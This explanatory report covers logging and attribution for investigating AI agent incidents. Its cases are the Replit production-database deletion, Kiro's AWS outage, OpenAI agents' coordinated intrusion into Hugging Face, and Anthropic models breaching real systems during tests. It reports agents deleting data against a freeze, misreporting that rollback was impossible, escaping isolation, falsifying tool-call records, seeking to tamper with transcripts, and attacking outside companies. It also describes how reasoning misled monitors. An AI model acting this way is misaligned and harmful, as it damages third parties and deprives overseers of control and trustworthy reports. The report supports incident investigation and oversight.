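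Most of the remaining detail comes from Lemkin's screenshots of the chat. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze. It agreed that it had, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The question contained the accusation, and language models often go along with what a user suggests. The command and its output were probably still in the conversation, so the agent's messages are reasonable evidence of what it ran, but poor evidence of why, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards.

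The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The false claim still spread to Analytics India Magazine, which reported that there was no way to undo the operation, and to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that describes permanent data loss. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

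The empty query results are harder to explain. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it saw an empty database and assumed the push would be safe. If the tables were empty before 4:26, something else had already removed the data. If the queries failed or looked in the wrong place, the push probably destroyed it. The public accounts all blame the push, and they are probably right. A database log with row counts could rule out an earlier deletion, which a chat transcript can't do.

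### The Kiro outage

Around 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. As The Standard summarised the report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the cause.

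Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* dates the statement to 20 February. Amazon said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The company also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work.

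The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account could be true even if the permissions were wrong. An agent could have chosen a destructive fix, and an overly broad role could have let it through. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to. Logs could show whether Kiro issued the deletion, whether an engineer approved that particular step, and what the role allowed. They can't settle whether to call the result user error or AI error, which is partly a matter of labels.

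A second person may never have approved the agent's changes, so there may be no approval to find. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Amazon confirms that it added mandatory peer review for production access.

Amazon also disputes the number of incidents. The Financial Times reported at least two, and The Decoder names Amazon Q Developer, another coding tool, alongside Kiro. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected an internal system, but neither gives enough detail to check.

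A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. If every change carried a field naming the agent that made it, anyone with access to the records could count the incidents that involved an agent's changes without relying on someone else's summary.

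### The fields that would settle the disputes

| Field | Replit | Kiro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment label | The address of the database the agent used, and whether production shared it | The account, region and environment that the deletion targeted, and how Kiro's prompt described them |
| Credential and permissions | The database account and its right to drop tables | The role and its policy at the time of the deletion |
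| Approval record | Any approval given after the freeze began, and whether the harness asked for one | Whether the engineer approved the whole task or the deletion itself |
| Instruction in force | The text of `replit.md` and of Lemkin's messages in the request that produced the push | The engineer's request and any standing rules in the same prompt |
| Exact command | The script behind `db:push`, the schema file and the SQL that reached the database | Each command or cloud request, with its arguments |
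| Effect reported by the target | Row counts before and after 4:26, and the log of the restore | Which resources disappeared, when, and when the service recovered |

Some of these are hard to get. For example, the instruction in force is the text in the model's prompt, not the file on disk. `replit.md` may have contained the freeze instruction at 4:26, but only the captured request would show whether the model received it.

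The line that the agent typed also doesn't show exactly what ran, because `npm run db:push` runs whatever the project has defined under that name. Prisma, which makes a database toolkit, describes its `prisma db push` command as updating the database to match the schema in the code. The effect of such a command depends on the schema file and the database's contents, so a trace containing only the command leaves out most of what determined the result.

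A sensible team fixes permissions immediately after an incident, so the current policy is poor evidence of what the role allowed in December. An investigator needs the policy's history to establish that. Amazon's term "misconfigured" also means that the actual permissions differed from the intended ones, so the investigator needs a record of what was intended. That would be in a design document or a change request, if anyone wrote it down.

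### Identifiers that connect the records

Trace context is the cleanest way to connect an agent's trace to the records kept by the systems it changed. If a web service logs the incoming trace context header, an investigator can search that log for the trace identifier and find every request the run made to the service. Requests to Model Context Protocol servers carry the same identifiers in their `_meta` field, and Claude Code passes them to the shell commands it runs. This method works only if every program in the chain passes the identifiers on and the target system stores them.

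Many database protocols have no place for a trace header, so developers put the identifiers in a comment at the end of the query:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01'
/*traceparent='00-7f3a…-2ce1…-01'*/
```

The database ignores the comment when it runs the query but keeps it in the statement log if statement logging is on. PostgreSQL, for example, leaves it off by default. The tool server or the database library should add the comment, because a model could omit it or copy an old identifier from earlier in the conversation. A different comment on every query can make it harder for a database to reuse its preparation of repeated queries, but this matters much less for an agent that runs a few dozen queries than for a busy website.

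Cloud platforms have their own identifiers. On AWS, a program usually gets temporary permissions by assuming a role, which starts a named session. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, includes the session name. Administrators can require that name to identify the user or the agent, but it can be lost when a program uses one role to assume another. AWS (2021) introduced a source identity to solve this, which stays the same through the whole chain of roles and appears in CloudTrail for most actions.

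These fields can identify the person but don't separate the person from an agent running on the same laptop. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how to add the agent. Coding agents set environment variables for the commands they start, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` and `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. A small program on the laptop reads these when a command needs AWS credentials. The company's login service then puts the agent's name and session into a signed token, and AWS copies them into CloudTrail. Simplified, Steele's sample record looks like this:

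```
eventTime        2026-12-01T11:22:45Z
eventName        GetCallerIdentity
role / session   agent-creds-demo / aidan@amp
onBehalfOf       aidan
agent            amp
agent_session    T-01a23088-…
agent_evidence   env
```

The record names both the person and the coding agent, Amp, and its session identifier leads to the conversation. The identifier doesn't lead to a particular tool call, so an investigator still has to match the call by time and operation. A feature of macOS 27 lets the login service check that the request came from an unmodified copy of the credential program, so an agent can't simply send a false answer. An agent could still start a command with the variables removed and detach it from its parent process. Steele says the design is meant to improve operations rather than to stop a malicious agent, and that the demonstration code is AI-generated and not closely reviewed.

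AWS may soon make this kind of detection unnecessary. On 1 December 2026 it announced IAM for Agents. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), this will give every agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials. The announcement did not explain how these will relate to existing roles. If an agent's identity only adds a label to a broad role, the log will improve, but the agent will still be able to do as much damage.

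Commit identifiers connect a run to the code it changed. Git calculates the identifier from the commit's contents and history, so it identifies the exact version of every file. In the Replit case, the right commit would show what `db:push` ran and which tables the schema contained, as long as the agent had committed its edits before running the command. If the deployment system also logs the commit, an investigator can follow a change from the agent's session to the live service. If a developer combines several commits into one before merging, the combined commit has a new identifier, and the one in the trace may no longer appear in the main branch.

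### One join, step by step

In the staging run, the agent's trace contains a timeout followed by a successful repeat that affected 0 rows. Suppose the tool server adds a query comment to each attempt, and app-db-2 keeps an audit log. The harness records this, by its own clock:

```
trace   span   call      sent          ended         outcome
7f3a    2ce1   call_02   10:15:09.20   10:15:39.20   timeout
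7f3a    44f8   call_02   10:15:40.10   10:15:40.30   0 rows
```

The database records this, by its own clock:

```
comment     account      started       committed     rows
7f3a-2ce1   ops_shared   10:15:05.30   10:15:36.00   4,812
7f3a-44f8   ops_shared   10:15:36.15   10:15:36.25   0
```

The investigator searches the database log for trace `7f3a` and finds two statements, each with a span identifier that matches it to an attempt. The attempt that timed out deleted 4,812 rows, so the repeat had none left to delete. The log also records the database account, `ops_shared`, but the investigator would need the account's permissions at the time to see why a staging task could write to production.

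The harness and database clocks disagree, so the database seems to have started the first DELETE almost four seconds before the harness sent it. Anyone who compared the timestamps directly would also conclude that the deletion finished at 10:15:36, three seconds before the timeout, and might look for a network fault that delayed the reply.

Durations avoid the problem because each one comes from a single clock. The first DELETE took 30.70 seconds, but the harness waited only 30.00 before timing out. The database can't have started the DELETE before the harness sent it, so it must have finished after the timeout.

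To place other entries from the database log on the harness's timeline, the investigator needs the size of the difference. Let *d* be the number of seconds by which the harness's clock is ahead. The repeat gives two limits:

- The database can't start before the harness sends the command, so 36.15 + *d* ≥ 40.10, and *d* is at least 3.95.
- The database can't finish after the harness receives the reply, so 36.25 + *d* ≤ 40.30, and *d* is at most 4.05.

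The harness's clock was therefore about four seconds ahead, and the deletion committed at about 10:15:40.00 by that clock. The investigator can now check, for example, whether someone changed the account's permissions before or after a user approved the DELETE. The estimate of the clock difference is this precise only because the repeated call was quick. A call that took ten seconds could leave up to ten seconds of uncertainty.

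PostgreSQL's ordinary statement log records each statement before it runs, without a row count, so a DELETE entry doesn't prove that any rows were deleted. The audit extension pgAudit can add the number of rows.

### Where the match breaks down

Without the query comments, the investigator would have to match by account, time and the text of the statement. That works if only one agent uses the account. If a nightly job and three engineers also use `ops_shared`, it may be impossible to tell apart two similar DELETE commands run in the same minute. Teleport, which sells access controls, gives a cloud example in which a user asks an agent to list storage buckets. CloudTrail accurately records the agent's identity, something like `agentcore-bot`, but not the user's.

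Comments reduce this problem but don't remove it, because any program that can log in as `ops_shared` can write any trace identifier in a comment, including one copied from another run. The database checks the account's credentials but not the comment. A separate account for each agent therefore gives stronger evidence of which agent ran a statement, and it lets a team remove one agent's access without affecting the others. Tianzhou also recommends separate identities, and argues that the system that ran a statement should write the record of it. His company sells a product that does this, but the Replit case supports his argument, since what the agent said about the rollback was false.

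Target systems often don't log reads. Many teams configure their databases to log only changes, because reads are far more numerous. CloudTrail's default settings also leave out reads of individual files in Amazon's S3 storage service. In the Replit case, a log of changes could show the push but not the earlier queries that came back empty, so it couldn't show whether those queries went to the right tables. Unlogged reads matter even more when an agent may have leaked data, because the lack of an entry is then no evidence that the agent didn't read a file, and the agent's trace may be the only record.

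Actions can also outlast the call that started them. When a client times out and disconnects, PostgreSQL by default often continues running the statement, because it may not detect the lost connection until it tries to send a reply. A harness that treats a timeout as a failure may repeat a command that is still running. Repeating the staging DELETE did no further harm, but repeating a payment or a command to create a server could.

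Cloud services are designed to keep making changes after a call returns. A request to delete an environment may return within a second, confirming only that the service has accepted it. The service then removes the resources over several minutes, and the log may attribute those steps to the service rather than to the agent's session. An investigator who searches the log only between the start and end of the agent's tool call would find the request but miss most of the deletions. If Kiro did delete and recreate the environment in December, most of the evidence of the 13-hour interruption would probably be timestamped after its call returned.

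## The Hugging Face intrusion: investigating 1,200 agents from their records

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out what roughly 1,200 agents had done together, using a separate transcript for each agent. This was harder than matching one agent's trace to one database log, which is manageable.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. While looking for ways to cheat, agents began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, a package repository they shared. They also used it to reach the internet and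 found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack that ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts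 of the agents' reasoning.

The investigators' transcripts contained the models' raw reasoning, which Claude Code's telemetry never includes, but lacked simpler facts such as when each action happened and why a run ended.

### Three visits

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the Artifactory folder that served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and folders, and 1.2 million of these had the prefix that agents used for messages. Most were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembly, the board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, one per run, many of them millions of tokens long.

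They did not have all of this at the start:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them, of which they found three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

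The cause was how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. It had searched for signs of known intrusion steps, such as mentions of particular vulnerabilities, which tends to find runs that investigators already know how to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set.

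The larger set filled gaps and also corrected mistakes. From it, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They had thought it was a phase of some project.

They then repeated the test on 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They therefore estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

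The test would also miss any agent that joined the attack without using the main board, because both the transcripts and the sampled messages came from that board. Some agents did communicate elsewhere, for example by sharing files on an outside service. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through Artifactory. The investigators have no such estimate for messages sent outside Artifactory, only an impression from the transcripts that they were a small minority.

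### Rebuilding the clock

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for the actions in between. Some runs lasted for days, so investigators often couldn't tell from the transcripts alone which of two agents had acted first. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover the timestamps with the time and computing power available. It did retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, so at least some of the timestamps existed in another record.

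Wijk and colleagues estimated the rest. They found moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. Suppose an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:30, with 30 steps in between. The method would place the tenth step at 10:10. If the third step had actually taken 20 minutes and the others had split the remaining ten minutes equally, the tenth step would have ended at about 10:23.

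To check the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. However, known times tend to cluster, so the checks mostly covered parts of transcripts where times were easy to estimate. One event in the timeline seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or an AI classifier had misread the event.

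The agents often saw the real time only because they had internet access that they weren't supposed to have, so the runs would have been harder to date if OpenAI's isolation had worked better.

Timestamping every action from one clock outside the agents' containers would have made all this work unnecessary and added only a few bytes to each record. If OpenAI had kept even an OpenTelemetry trace without content alongside the transcripts, with the same tool call identifiers in both, the investigators could have matched the agents' reasoning to the times of their actions.

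### Links between runs

The transcripts had no field listing the other runs that used the same Artifactory server. To trace how a stolen credential had spread, the investigators had to search the transcripts for the text of a message to find which agents wrote and read it.

Doing this at scale introduced errors. The investigators had an AI model pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, then matched the two lists. The resulting dataset contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board did. Some were duplicates, but the investigators think more were messages that agents tried and failed to post, which appear in the transcripts but not on the board.

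The names on the board were also weak evidence of identity, because agents chose their own and could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. Many agents seem to have put the time in their messages, since one from 21:13 UTC contains the code "OS2113". To coordinate with each other, the agents had added some of the fields that the transcripts lacked.

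Investigators couldn't have identified each run by its login in Artifactory's own log. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads after an earlier break-in, but agents could still reach parts of the server without logging in.

OpenAI could have solved this outside the containers. The system that starts each run could have attached a run identifier to every request leaving the container, and shared services could have logged it. A single query could then have listed every run that used the message board's folder. Linking each run to the shared resource makes more sense than linking it to every other run, because 1,200 runs form about 719,000 possible pairs. For the few most important messages, an OpenTelemetry span can also link to a span in another trace, which could connect the agent that posted a credential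 to the agent that used it.

### Why runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped.

The investigators suspect that something external killed the runs. The agents came from two batches with different start times, so they were unlikely to run out of budget together, and the investigators saw no discussion of a shared deadline on the board. But they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI's list of key events doesn't help, because it has no entry between 21:06 on 11 July and 06:29 the next morning.

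It matters why these runs stopped, because the attack weakened sharply afterwards, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. If a person at OpenAI stopped the runs, somebody may have noticed a problem a week before the company says it connected its agents to the attack. The timing was luck if the runs ended because of a scheduler or a server crash.

The end of a transcript isn't reliable evidence that a run ended, either. In the test of 100 messages, three came from agents whose transcripts had ended half an hour, two hours and three and a half hours earlier. The last of these came from a background process that the agent had started. The agent's container was evidently still running, but the agent itself may not have been.

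A useful termination record would give the time, the cause (finished, out of budget, crashed, stopped by a scheduler or stopped by a person) and whether any background processes survived. The scheduler has to write it, since a killed process can't. OpenTelemetry's finish-reason attribute doesn't cover this, because it applies to a single model response.

Container resets left a different kind of gap, because each reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, while its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from erased periods, both sent by the same agent. That agent later saw some of its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. An append-only log would avoid this loss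 by recording each reset as an event and keeping the actions that preceded it.

### Records within the agents' reach

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of tool calls. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they can't rule it out.

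OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because the investigators read transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or its own review may have missed these cases. OpenAI had already seen drafts of the investigators' report, so it could have explained the difference.

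Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but this cruder tampering didn't affect the transcripts, because a separate system wrote them. But keeping a log out of an agent's reach protects only what has already been written. The recorder still relies on the tool environment for an accurate account of what ran. Checking that account requires a second record from something the agent doesn't control, such as the host machine, a network gateway or the target system.

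The copy of the message board is weaker evidence in this respect. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a week after agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory. The investigators saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, but they had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems. Daily copies to separate storage would have preserved versions from before the agents had that access.

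Security logs need the same protection. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's internal stores, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A log is independent of the agents only if they can't reach its credentials. The account that writes to the log should be able to add records but not change or delete them.

### Too much to read

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of 3 million tokens, or about 2.2 million words. The investigators had 1,300 transcripts and six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass over 1,300 transcripts of this length would take about ten minutes.

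Wijk and colleagues say these AI readers were often unreliable. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote about an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI reader said the first review might have overstated the problem. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check.

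GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt they would have caught any. A model from another company would have been a better choice for at least some of the checks, though OpenAI might not have allowed its transcripts outside the company.

Results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. Under one strict classifier, at least 20% of agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%. The search for falsified tool calls found 96 transcripts but missed at least one that the investigators knew about from other evidence, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

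Better fields would have reduced the amount of text to read. A network log can record whether a run sent requests towards Hugging Face, and nobody should need a language model to infer this from millions of words. Agents often went through Artifactory or other relays, so the log would need to include the requests that Artifactory made on each run's behalf.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company also used AI readers, which analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The METR and Redwood investigators had the same problem until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Any organisation that might have to investigate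 an attack should check in advance that it has a model that can analyse the evidence without filters blocking the requests.

### What the companies' own logs add

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the METR and Redwood report is 91. OpenAI's report seems to draw heavily on server and network logs, since its table of events gives times to the minute and sometimes the server's response code. It also goes back to April, while the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

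The two timelines match closely on the main steps. OpenAI dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to 09:41 on 10 July, and the investigators put it at around 09:40. OpenAI dates the first command run on a Hugging Face worker to 16:07 on 11 July, and the investigators put it at around 16:00. This suggests that the reconstructed clock is roughly accurate, although the investigators took some technical details of the attack from the companies' timelines.

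The two accounts differ on when the message board began. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a folder, while the investigators date it to about 23:00. The investigators' account probably explains the gap. It says that the agent that founded the board first created some test folders, and realised only about seven hours later that it could use folder names to ask other agents for help. A server log would contain the same kind of entry for a test and a message, so the agent's reasoning is needed to tell them apart.

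The accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI reader tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining. Of these, 97 agents mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that most agents had both.

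Hugging Face could tell from its logs what the attackers did but not who they were. In its first disclosure, the company said that the attacker's model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the company's later count of about 17,600 actions, with 7,677 on 11 July, the day activity on the message board peaked. The count also includes 3,779 actions on 9 July, before the agents had found the Hugging Face credentials they used in the attack, so it evidently covers preparation on other systems and not only what the agents did inside Hugging Face.

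The two companies connected their investigations partly by luck. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it heard that the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face had replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

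These matches are strong evidence because each company found them separately. The later reports are less independent because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. A shared trace identifier would have made the match faster, but attackers have no reason to pass one on. Investigators can expect to find credentials, server addresses and account names on both sides of an intrusion, so logs should keep them in a form that is searchable but safe, such as a hash of each credential.

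OpenAI also had warnings that it didn't fully act on. On 27 June, its monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The company now plans to monitor the reasoning of all models connected to tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. It says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

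### The access that METR asks for

METR had set out what such investigations need shortly before its researchers' first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which aims to establish why agents misbehaved and whether training caused it. The August investigation had only part of this access:

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
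| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for the main board, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
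| The ability to run AI classifiers over training data, for example to count similar incidents | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For deeper investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI examined the training data and found that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication. The finding is plausible and would explain a lot, but the outside investigators had no opportunity to check it.

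Locking away the research model was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents behaved as they did. A company could keep a model secure and still allow such a test by letting investigators run it in a sealed environment under supervision.

METR's list also leaves out the records of the systems that start, stop and connect runs. Even with every full transcript and permission to rerun every model, the investigators might still not have known what happened at 01:30 on 12 July, because if a scheduler or an engineer stopped those runs, the evidence is in the scheduler's log.

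## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts to find out whether its own models had ever broken into real systems without anyone noticing. Unlike the investigators of that attack, Anthropic had no known incident to start from. It found four incidents, one about seven months old. A reliable record of whether each run could reach the internet would have made all four much easier to find.

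### Three searches

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did.

| Model | Way to the internet | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
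| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Directly from its own machine | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With credentials it found during the exercise | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
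| An internal research model | Through the machines it was meant to attack | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | By the same path as the research model | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the first three incidents. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the activity on its own.

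Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, explains that the company had used AI agents to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while collecting files for an independent review by METR, and found the January incident in it.

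Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the selected transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

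Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that misses half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The four also came from similar exercises, so they test the search on only one kind of transcript. A stronger test would be to plant invented incidents of other kinds among the 481 million transcripts and count how many the search finds.

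The second stage also depends on a model's judgement, and the reasoning in a transcript can mislead the model that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which also uses Claude to review transcripts, on the first three incidents. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the research model's transcript, where the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Reviewing each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would make sense, but this is easy only if the record stores reasoning in a separate field.

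### Inferring internet access from text

Anthropic's first stage looked for addresses because the transcripts evidently had no reliable field for internet access. The first search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic was wrong about the runs it missed.

Addresses in the text are a poor substitute for that field. A transcript can contain a web address because the model quoted documentation, wrote a link into a program or attacked a fictional company's site on a sealed network. This probably explains why the first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts when the four incidents involved only seven runs. The scan can also miss real internet access. A program on the test machine might contact an outside server and print only "done", and if a run reaches the internet through another machine, its transcript may contain only that machine's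 private address.

Even a genuine public address doesn't prove that the system behind it was real, because test environments often imitate real sites. Mythos 5 misjudged this kind of evidence during its run when it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged.

Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of actions. Searches that use a model to review transcripts may therefore work better if the model also sees some tool results without the surrounding reasoning and messages.

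Transcripts can also mislead readers about the effects of an action. Anthropic first reported in its September assessment that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The next day the company issued a correction, saying that the model had tried several and entered only one. Logs from those systems would normally show which attempts succeeded.

A log of network connections is much better evidence of internet access than a transcript. In July, Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, so at least some logs existed. If each entry had carried a run identifier, an investigator could have searched for connections from supposedly sealed test networks to public addresses. That search could have found all seven runs, including the first in January, without using a model to read transcripts.

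### The prompt and the running configuration

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Neither company knew about it until the July review. The transcripts contained the prompt's description of the network but not the network's actual settings, so a person reading them would have started from the same false premise as the model. A transcript of an attack on a company's website could therefore describe the assigned exercise on a sealed network or a serious incident on an open one.

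A good record would keep four things separate: what the prompt declared, what the settings allowed, what a test connection could reach and what the run actually contacted. For a run like the research model's, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets, it could look like this:

```
declared      no internet access
configured    agent's machine: blocked    target machine: no rule
measured      agent's machine: closed     target machine: open
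contacted     about 9,000 public addresses
```

The harness could compare the first and third lines before the model starts and refuse to begin the run if they conflict. The fourth line would still be needed, because a test connection can miss a path. One test from the agent's own machine would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 exercise. It would probably have missed the faults in the other three, where the models went through other machines or used credentials they found along the way.

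In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. For most evaluations, it had also run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to monitor network activity during the run. Saving the results of these checks with each transcript would add very little work. But a partner that runs the environment may hold the network log, so the developer needs an agreement to receive it with the transcripts.

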